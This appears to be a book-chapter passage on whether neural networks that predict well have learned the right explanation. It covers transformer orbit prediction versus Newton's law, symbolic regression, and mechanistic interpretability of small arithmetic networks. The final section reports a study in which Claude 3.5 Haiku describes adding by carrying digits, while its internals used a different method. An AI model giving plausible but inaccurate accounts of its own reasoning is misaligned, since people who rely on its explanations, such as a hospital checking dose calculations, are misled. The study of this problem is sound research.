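Like some of the people in the feed experiment, a network can give right answers without having the right idea. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this in the motion of planets, where everybody agrees that the right idea is the law of gravity.

Johannes Kepler, whose laws served earlier as an example of compression, could calculate where a planet would be but not why it moved that way. Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force that pulls any two bodies together:

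F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict orbits and then tested whether it had learned anything like this law.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The stars had between half and five times the mass of our sun, and no planet had more than a thousandth of the sun's mass. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the pull of the planets on one another, which is tiny. They recorded each solar system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced either a week or six months apart.

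The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 109 million weights. A language model predicts the next word from a fixed vocabulary, so the researchers divided each position coordinate into 7,000 bins that acted like words.

The trained network predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit the data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.) Its mean squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that every planet stays where it was. This accuracy doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. It might calculate forces, continue the curve of an ellipse, or use rules of thumb that nobody has named.

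### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues relied on the fact that a learner's assumptions show when it has little data, rather than trying to read the answer from the network's weights. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some over others, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. Someone who knows the law of gravity and sees a few new measurements will favour rules that depend on masses, distances and speeds.

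Their test, the inductive bias probe, works as follows:

1. Choose the facts that, according to Newton, settle what the planet will do next. These are the two masses, the planet's position relative to the star, and its relative velocity. Together they are called the state.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, such as a weighted sum of these numbers, and give the answers for 100 examples.
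3. Fine-tune the network on the examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Do this separately for 100 invented tasks, and record what each of the 100 resulting networks outputs for the same new orbits.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states tend to get similar outputs, and compare the result with a simple model that receives the state directly.

The probe tests which orbits the network treats alike. It doesn't mark any single output as wrong, since more than one rule could be right. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

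### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, and gave it the true force at 1% of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the strongest on each path had a length of one, which takes the masses out of the problem. A person who knew Newton's law would only have to point each force at the sun and make its length inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network's forces matched the true ones poorly. A very simple method, which received the true state and averaged the forces from the two most similar labelled cases, did well.

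The researchers also fine-tuned the network to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its outputs followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that accurately fits a set of numbers. The search builds candidate formulas from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) describes three main ways to search. One fits the coefficients of a fixed list of terms, another generates formulas by imitating evolution, and the third uses properties such as symmetry to split the problem into simpler ones.

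Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of the network's outputs, which they called galaxies.

| Source of the forces | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
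| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the network's five formulas leave out distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, as in the simulation, the formula for sample 2 is nearly constant, because cos(2.19 m₁) is very close to 1 for every planet. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers ran it on forces from the simple method that received the true state.

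Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This goes too far, because each sample was a random selection of 1,000 points from the outputs of one fine-tuned network. When no short formula fits the outputs well, a search for one can easily return a different bad formula for each sample. The results do show that the network's outputs don't follow Newton's law.

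The second force task was also harder than it looks. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, m₁, which gives G × m₂ / r². Because m₁ cancels out, a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path, so the path alone doesn't reveal the planet's mass or the force on it. To make the task possible, the researchers included two labelled forces from each test planet in the training data. The network then had to infer and retain a separate mass for each of 1,000 planets, while the simple method was given the masses.

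This objection doesn't apply to the test on our own solar system, where the masses played no part. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in which both bodies visibly move, so their masses can be inferred from their motion. That network did badly too. The formula the search found for its forces was m₁ / e^r, which at least gets weaker with distance.

In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the rest. They were told that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, though Newton's formula surely appeared many times in the models' training text. A learner has to recognise where a law applies, as well as be able to state it, in order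 to use it.

### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tried the probe on two simpler worlds. In the first, something moves along a line of up to five positions, and the network sees only its moves (left, right or stay). MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this to a frog on a row of lily pads. Keeping count of the moves gives the frog's position. In the second, the network sees the moves of a game of Othello, in which two players place tiles on a board of 64 squares, and the state is the arrangement of tiles on the board.

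Here the researchers could score the probe with two numbers: how often two sequences that lead to the same state get the same output, and how often two that lead to different states get different outputs. Both are scaled so that 0 is no better than having no information and 1 is perfect. Both are needed because a network that always gave the same output would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

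| Transformer | Same state, same output | Different states, different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five positions, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five positions, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, no earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained transformer's top choice for the next move was legal every time on the line and 99.9% of the time in Othello. Yet training on 20 million Othello games did not improve its probe scores. On the line, an older type of network that updates a running memory after each move scored much higher on the probe than the transformer, at 0.78 and 0.92.

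One possible reason is that a network trained only to predict the next move gains little from telling apart two Othello boards that hold different tiles but allow the same next moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced boards with some wrong squares but exactly the right set of legal moves. On the probe, networks were also more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same moves.

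A network with incomplete knowledge of the board and a poor probe score can still have learned something that helps with new tasks. Training on games raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more tiles from 75% to 96%, though its probe scores had not improved. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores generally do better on such tasks, but the transformer's improvement shows that the correlation is imperfect.

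### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

Every test of the orbit network so far has involved fine-tuning, which changes the network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this change destroyed what the researchers were looking for. In its experiments, some neurons encoded the planet's distance from the star before fine-tuning but not afterwards. A network that no longer encodes distance can't output a force that depends on it. The paper attributes the loss to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

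This might explain the bad arrows in our own solar system, which has only one sun. It explains less about the search for a formula, since Vafa and colleagues describe sampling the systems for that search with stars of different masses. The law also depends on mass, and a network can encode distance without combining it with a mass to get a force.

The objection matters if the question is how the original network predicted orbits, because tests that alter the network are a poor guide to that. It matters less for what Vafa and colleagues wanted to know, which was whether the network's learning would help with new problems. People use large pretrained models for new problems, and knowledge that disappears when the network starts on one is of little help.

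*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines the original network without fine-tuning it. Liu and colleagues suspected a more basic fault. Each of the 7,000 bins starts out as a random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. They used linear probing, which looks for a weighted sum of each bin's numbers that gives its true position. The best weighted sum reached an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted with it appears as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't work out distances, let alone forces.

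But the network must have more precise information about positions than the map shows, because it predicted them with an R² above 0.9999. That information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up, or in a later layer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility.

### A Keplerian network and a Newtonian one

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers with three simple inductive biases, none of which mentions gravity:

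- spatial smoothness: the network receives coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, so nearby positions look similar from the start
- spatial stability: the earlier positions it sees in training contain small random errors, so it learns to cope with its own mistakes
- temporal locality: it sees only the last two positions instead of the last 100

The random errors were needed because the network used ordinary numbers. Without the errors, such a network, continuing from its own outputs, soon predicted that planets would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. This may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. With the errors added, ordinary numbers gave more accurate paths than bins for every amount of training data.

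The first two changes did not produce Newton's law. A transformer that saw 100 positions had learned something closer to Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses. Linear probing recovered the length, width and direction of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly. When the researchers cut the number of positions to two, probing recovered the force instead.

| | Network that sees 2 positions | Network that sees 100 positions |
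|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the path | larger | smaller |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step, roughly:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The last term bends the planet's path towards the sun. Without it, the planet would continue in a straight line at the same speed. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around the sun at (0, 0), in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. Its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

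A network that is given only two positions and predicts well must therefore compute something equivalent to the pull. That makes the high R² for force less surprising, but the network's method is no less Newtonian. The result is still narrower than Newton's law, because every sun in the experiment had the same mass, so the network could learn how the pull depends on distance but not on mass. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not give their network new tasks. They expect it to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation.

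Linear probing can find a quantity that a network encodes but doesn't use. A stronger test changes the quantity inside the network and checks whether the output changes accordingly. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, reports on a study of simple oscillators that combined such causal tests with correlations. The study concluded that the transformers computed the motion with the matrix exponential, as physicists do. So transformers do sometimes use a physicist's method, though an oscillator is a simpler system than a planet.

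The last row of the table may matter most for the gap between predictive accuracy and explanatory adequacy. The network that captured forces better was worse at predicting paths. With only two positions, a small error in one throws off the estimate of the planet's speed, while fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages such errors out. A researcher choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would have picked the Keplerian one.

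### Newton's law from the real solar system

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) recovered Newton's law of gravity three years before the study by Vafa and colleagues. The researchers used NASA's records of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained their model on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals and kept three more years for testing.

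They first trained a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, a small neural network computed a vector that served as the force. Each body also had one adjustable number that served as its mass. Training adjusted the weights and these numbers together until the network predicted the accelerations accurately. It predicted the next half hour well, but its predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months.

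Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the small neural network that computed forces. The search tested over a hundred million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. The highest-scoring formula had the form of Newton's law. The full network's estimates of the masses had been off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the small neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the small neural network had.

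Lemos and colleagues are open about how much they had built in:

- Newton's second law, because the network divided each body's total force by its mass to get the acceleration
- Newton's third law, because the two forces in a pair were always equal and opposite
- the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up
- the assumption that only relative positions matter, and training on randomly rotated data so that direction in space would not matter either
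- logarithms and relative errors, so that weak forces counted as much as strong ones
- a preference for short formulas, and the distance between the bodies as a ready-made input

The system still had to find the masses and discover that the force grows with both of them and falls with the square of the distance. But it didn't have to discover that there are forces, because the designers had given forces their own place in the network, so they knew where to run the search. Nobody knew whether the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had such a place. Lemos and colleagues think no method can discover a theory without some assumptions, and the later studies fit that view. Liu and colleagues needed weaker assumptions, but they found only a force in their network, not a formula for it.

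### Whether prediction should be the goal

Statisticians disagreed about this long before transformers. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described one group of statisticians who assume a simple model of how the data arose and estimate its parameters, and another who treat the process as unknown and look for whatever algorithm predicts best. He thought his profession relied far too much on the first approach, because conclusions from a model that fits nature badly may be wrong. He also pointed out that many different models can be equally accurate, which he called the Rashomon effect. He used this to criticize people who read too much into a single simple model, but it also applies to accurate networks. If many mechanisms lead to the same predictions, a network's accuracy can't show that it has found the right one.

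Galit Shmueli argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that explaining and predicting call for different choices at every stage of research. A model closer to the true causes can predict worse than a simpler, false one, because its extra parameters are hard to estimate from limited, noisy data. Similarly, the Newtonian network has the better mechanism but is more sensitive to noise.

Several papers from 2026 continue this debate. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, want AI for science to learn mechanisms that it can reuse across many observations. They cite the old example of a flagpole and its shadow. If you know the angle of the sun, you can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the length, but only the pole explains the shadow. They call the orbit network the starkest case of a gap between prediction and explanation.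 They also cite models of gene activity in single cells, which have not yet beaten simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

Posner and colleagues conclude that studying a network after training can't supply an explanation the network never learned, so training has to encourage the network to learn one. The two successes with gravity support this, since in both the researchers changed the network's design before training it. But a model built this way may predict less accurately, and someone who only wants to know tomorrow's weather has no reason to accept that.

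Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, are more willing to accept opaque models. They call a model interpretable if people can follow its structure, and explainable if people can also connect it to what physicists know. By these definitions, cos(cos(e^m₂)) is interpretable, because anyone with a calculator can follow it, but not explainable, because it corresponds to nothing in physics. They require a discovery to be both, but they accept an opaque network when it only speeds up a simulation that physicists already understand, provided that physicists check where it is reliable.

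In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2026) argues that scientists have more control over such methods the more fully the methods meet two conditions. The results have to respond to the standards of the field, and some scientist has to be able to follow, in the field's own terms, how the method reaches them. Ratti thinks scientists still control much besides the network's internal representations, so he rejects Paul Humphreys's view that machine learning pushes them out of science. But he also thinks that using machine learning can commit them to choices of method that affect the aims of science. The orbit study probably contains an example. Vafa and colleagues used bins because bins predicted better, and if Liu and colleagues are right, the bins kept the network from learning a good map of space.

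### Questions outside the data

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, think that testing a model on cases outside its training data only partly guards against mere fitting. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a fact if somebody built the theory to fit it, and otherwise predicts the fact. General relativity predicted in this sense that the sun would bend starlight. Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to find cancer in tissue images from one hospital. It ranked a random cancerous image above a random healthy one 98% of the time for new slides from that hospital, and 94% of the time for slides from another hospital that stained tissue differently. They argue that most such successes are still largely accommodation, because the new images contain the same patterns that training fitted the network to.

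The orbit network's R² of 0.9999 also looks like accommodation in this sense, because its test orbits, though new, came from the same simulation as its training orbits. The network failed on the force tasks, which required something other than predicting orbits.

Newton's law can be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when fitting it to orbits around the sun, such as how heavy Jupiter is. For a body on a roughly circular orbit, Newton's laws imply that the mass at the centre is r³ / T², where r is the distance in units of the earth's distance from the sun, T is the orbital period in years, and the mass is in units of the sun's. For the earth this gives 1³ / 1² = 1, the mass of the sun. Jupiter's moon Io orbits at a distance of 0.00282 and takes 0.00484 years, so Jupiter's mass is about 0.00096, or roughly a thousandth of the sun's. Kepler had found that r³ / T² is the same for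 every planet, but he could not have known that this number is the sun's mass.

The law can do this because mass and distance mean the same thing for any pair of bodies, so a person can apply the formula to Jupiter and Io as well as to the sun and the earth. Lemos and colleagues similarly say that their formula could model a galaxy, while the network they extracted it from could not. A short formula doesn't necessarily apply to new cases. The formula cos(cos(e^m₂)) is about as short as the law, but the search did not find it again in any of the other four samples from the same network.

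## Small networks explained through their weights

Nobody has established how the original orbit network made its predictions, but researchers have worked out from the weights how a few much smaller networks get their answers. They call this work mechanistic interpretability, and its most complete results are for tasks that a programmer could code in one line.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with more than 200,000 weights to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

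The network treats each number as an angle. If the numbers from 0 to 112 stand evenly spaced around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns drop out, as they do on a clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on the circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

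sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

A smaller example is 4 + 5 modulo 6. Six numbers spaced evenly around a circle are 60° apart, so 4 is at 240° and 5 is at 300°.

1. Look up the two points. The cosine and sine of 240° are −0.5 and −0.866, and those of 300° are 0.5 and −0.866.
2. Combine them. The cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(0.5) − (−0.866)(−0.866) = −0.25 − 0.75 = −1. The sine of the sum is (−0.866)(0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0.
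3. Score every possible answer c by cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c, which equals cos(a + b − c) and is highest when c is at the same angle as the sum.

The answers 0 to 5 score −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The highest-scoring answer is 3, the remainder when 9 is divided by 6.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network avoids such close results by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on one circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. A wrong answer that is next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

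### Removing parts of the network

To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss on the task. The loss is 0 if the network always gives the right answer a probability of 1, and 4.73 if it gives all 113 possible answers the same probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
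| Keep only the part of the neurons' output that carries the cosines and sines on the five circles | 0.00000012 |
| Remove everything from the final scores except the five circles | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the part of the neurons' output that carries those cosines and sines | 5.27 |

The improvements in the middle rows are tiny, but they matter because removing an important part that the explanation had missed should have made the network perform worse. The last row shows that without the parts identified as essential in the explanation, the network did worse than a uniform guess.

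The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues track learning that did not show in the network's accuracy. The network fitted its training pairs early but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. They tested it during training with only the five circles, and then without them, and found that the angle method had formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Accuracy on new pairs was still low during this time, and rose sharply as the network lost the answers it had memorised. For a time, then, this network had a good mechanism despite its low accuracy, unlike the orbit network, which was accurate but had a poor mechanism.

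### The same sums by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in different ways. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each input contributes. It used the angle method, which they call the clock. In another, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. This network also placed numbers on circles, but then averaged the two points.

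In the example with 4 and 5, the midpoint lies straight below the centre of the circle, at 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the angle of 3. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza because the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. It fails when two numbers are opposite each other. Modulo 6, the pairs 0 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 5 all have their midpoint at the centre, though their sums are 3, 5 and 1. With letters standing for angles, the two methods score an answer as follows:

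clock: cos(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. The reduced network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely on pairs that were certain distances apart. With three circles, the fixed-attention network reached 91%, while the clock network reached 100%.

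Someone who knows only that both networks add modulo 59 would get a perfect score on a simulation test for either. "It adds modulo 59" is also shorter than either explanation of the mechanism and yields the same answers, so it would rank higher under the conciseness proposal. That description is enough for someone who wants sums, but it would not help an engineer predict which sums will go wrong if she shrinks the network.

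Whether the clock and the pizza count as different methods depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. In one pizza network, a group of neurons favours answers about four apart. Each group favours a different set of answers, and the right answer is the one they have in common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same basic trigonometry outside transformers trained on symbols, in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

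Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues found that this layer doubles the angle in the pizza network, but they established this by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the layer does it. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The paper showed that each neuron in effect contributes a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, their total area would be exactly proportional to cos(a + b − c).

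Yip and colleagues used the weights alone to calculate how far the sum of the rectangles could be from the true area, without running the network on every pair of numbers. They counted the result as meaningful if the possible error was smaller than the area itself. That is a low standard, but meeting it gives some assurance that the explanation holds for all inputs.

### Grading an explanation by its proof

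Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of check in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They made the conciseness of mechanistic explanations measurable by using the explanations to prove statements of the form "this network is right on at least X% of all possible inputs". In their view, a good explanation allows a short proof of a high X.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Their weights implement a simple method, which gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever gets the attention. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. For the input 12, 40, 7, 33, the number 40 gets more than 5,000 times as much attention as 33. For 39, 39, 39, 40, the number 40 still gets slightly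 more than half of the total attention.

A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. But if each input had eight numbers instead of four, there would be 281 trillion inputs to check.

Knowing the mechanism reduces the work. The network's output depends on a weighted average of what it copies, so mixing two cases that it gets right can't produce a wrong answer. Suppose it answers 40 when the numbers are 40, 33 and two 12s, and also when they are 40, 33 and two 7s, in any order. Together with a few similar checks, these results guarantee that it answers 40 for 12, 40, 7, 33. The proof then has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The number of these inputs grows with the cube of the range of numbers, so Gross and colleagues call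 this the cubic proof.

Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. Any proof that leaves out a detail of the network has to assume the worst possible value for it.

| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
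| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof with 2 million operations is about 67 million times shorter than brute force, but it only guarantees that the network's error rate is below 30%, while the actual rate is below 0.1%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs and found the same trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its guarantee. They also found that, for proofs of a given kind, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. A tighter guarantee is therefore some evidence that an explanation is faithful.

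### Leftover noise

The simple pattern describes the networks' attention very well. In the matrix that determines attention, the component for size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. One might expect such a good approximation to give a short, tight proof.

This matrix is a product of several others, each of which fits its own simple pattern only approximately, with errors that look like random noise. These errors mostly don't build up when the network multiplies the matrices, but a proof that doesn't establish this has to allow for the worst combination. Similarly, the sum of 100 errors that are each +1 or −1 at random will usually be between −20 and 20, but without knowing the signs, you can guarantee only that it is between −100 and 100. In the networks, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

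Multiplying out the matrices would give the real error, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why the noise does no harm. If so, a person could know the mechanism and still have no short proof that it works.

This limits what the proofs can measure. The algebraic trick in the table doubled the guarantee, but by the researchers' count, about as much of the network remained unexplained. The trick uses knowledge that some parts of the network barely vary, but it also shows that a weak guarantee can come from a clumsy proof instead of a poor explanation. The proofs are also short only for a computer. A person can follow "attend to the largest number and copy it", but not 2 million operations. Gross and colleagues also admit that writing the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new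 about the networks.

### Larger networks

Proofs have already helped researchers choose between rival explanations. Two teams had reached different conclusions about how the same networks combine symmetries or rearrangements, such as shuffles of five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation that combined elements of both. They then wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, builds the idealised network that the explanation describes, and calculates a guaranteed limit on how far the real network can differ from it. If the explanation is false, the guarantee still holds but is weak.

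For shuffles of five objects, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. This counts against those explanations, although someone else might find a better way to turn them into proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for testing how accurate and how simple mechanistic explanations are, whatever method produced them.

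In all of this work, people had to write a new proof by hand for every kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) suggests automating this with a general recipe that could turn any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of a first network as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. The researchers tried the approach on TinyStories, a family of small language models that write children's stories, and checked part of their results on the somewhat larger Pythia models.

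The recipe does not yet give a useful guarantee for a whole language model. It works best if a single feature determines what each neuron does, but in an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of a neuron's input. Training crosscoders to concentrate the input on one feature raised this to 80% and made their description of the network's activity about 20% less accurate. The recipe gave useful bounds for single layers of neurons, but the errors add up across layers.

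Other work on real language models points to similar difficulties. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how closely readable approximations match parts of small open models and found that the match gets worse in later layers.

The complete explanations are of networks that do one simple task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more mechanisms to solve much harder problems.

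### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers can expect to find explanations in larger networks too. They reason that a network can do well on new cases only by picking up regularities in its training data, and that structure forms inside it as it does so. The computations that lead from input to output already explain the output implicitly. They call this implicit explanation the ur-explanation, and the researcher's job is to extract it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that some ur-explanations will be uninteresting, because a network may have memorised answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

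This view gives faithfulness a precise meaning. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also concerns the steps in between:

*An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the values that the model computes there.*

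Under this definition, the clock explanation fits Nanda and colleagues' network fairly well. It would give the right sums for a pizza network but the wrong intermediate values, so it would be faithful in behaviour only. The explanation "It adds modulo 59" gives no intermediate values. The definition can therefore be used to detect a difference that a simulation test would not show.

A complete copy of the weights would also match every intermediate value, so it would score perfectly under this definition even though nobody could understand it. Drawing on Wilkenfeld, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation should also compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. They add that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what she wants to do, including how close a match she needs. For example, an engineer who wants to steer a model roughly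 can accept a looser match than one who wants to guarantee that it is safe.

An ur-explanation also explains the model and not necessarily the world. The orbit network's, for example, may not involve gravity.

The most serious objection is that a large network may contain no explanation that a person could understand. It might, for example, rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its outputs but nobody can translate into human terms. The chess concepts that grandmasters seemed to learn from AlphaZero may be an intermediate case, because people can apparently use them but nobody has managed to state them.

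The other possible reason is that an explanation might have far too many steps, even if a person could understand each one. The theorems on short explanations do not establish how much a person could omit without losing what matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important about how such an intelligence behaves, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of the intelligence's important behaviour.

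They do not argue that either form is true, but they say mechanistic interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if the weak form were false. Even the strong form would not guarantee that a network is understandable in the ordinary sense, because an explanation that took forty years to read could satisfy it. The small networks provide little evidence either way. Their mechanisms turned out to be short, but the researchers had chosen tasks with short solutions and already knew the trigonometry they found in the weights.

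Perhaps hardly anyone needs to understand a whole language model. A hospital, for example, might want to know only how its model handles drug doses, and the mechanism for that could be short. But the hospital would also need to know that the rest of the network won't interfere, and Gross and colleagues could not prove that without a lot of computation, even for a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

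## Explanations that make sense but misdescribe the model

A language model's explanation of its answer can be sensible but wrong about how the model reached that answer. A hospital that wants to know how its model works out drug doses, for example, could ask the model instead of examining its weights. Such explanations are often short, plainly worded and sensible, but they can still be inaccurate. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found this when a model explained how it had done a simple sum.

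### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When the researchers asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Most people learn this method at school.

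The researchers' trace of the model's internals shows a different method, in which no step carries a 1. The model works on the sum in two ways at once. One estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which comes to about 92. The other finds only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate doesn't have to be very good, because the next closest is 85.

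The researchers found the same steps behind the 95 in the conversation where they had asked for an explanation, so the model had not switched to carrying there. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe how people add, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights in whatever way led to right answers.

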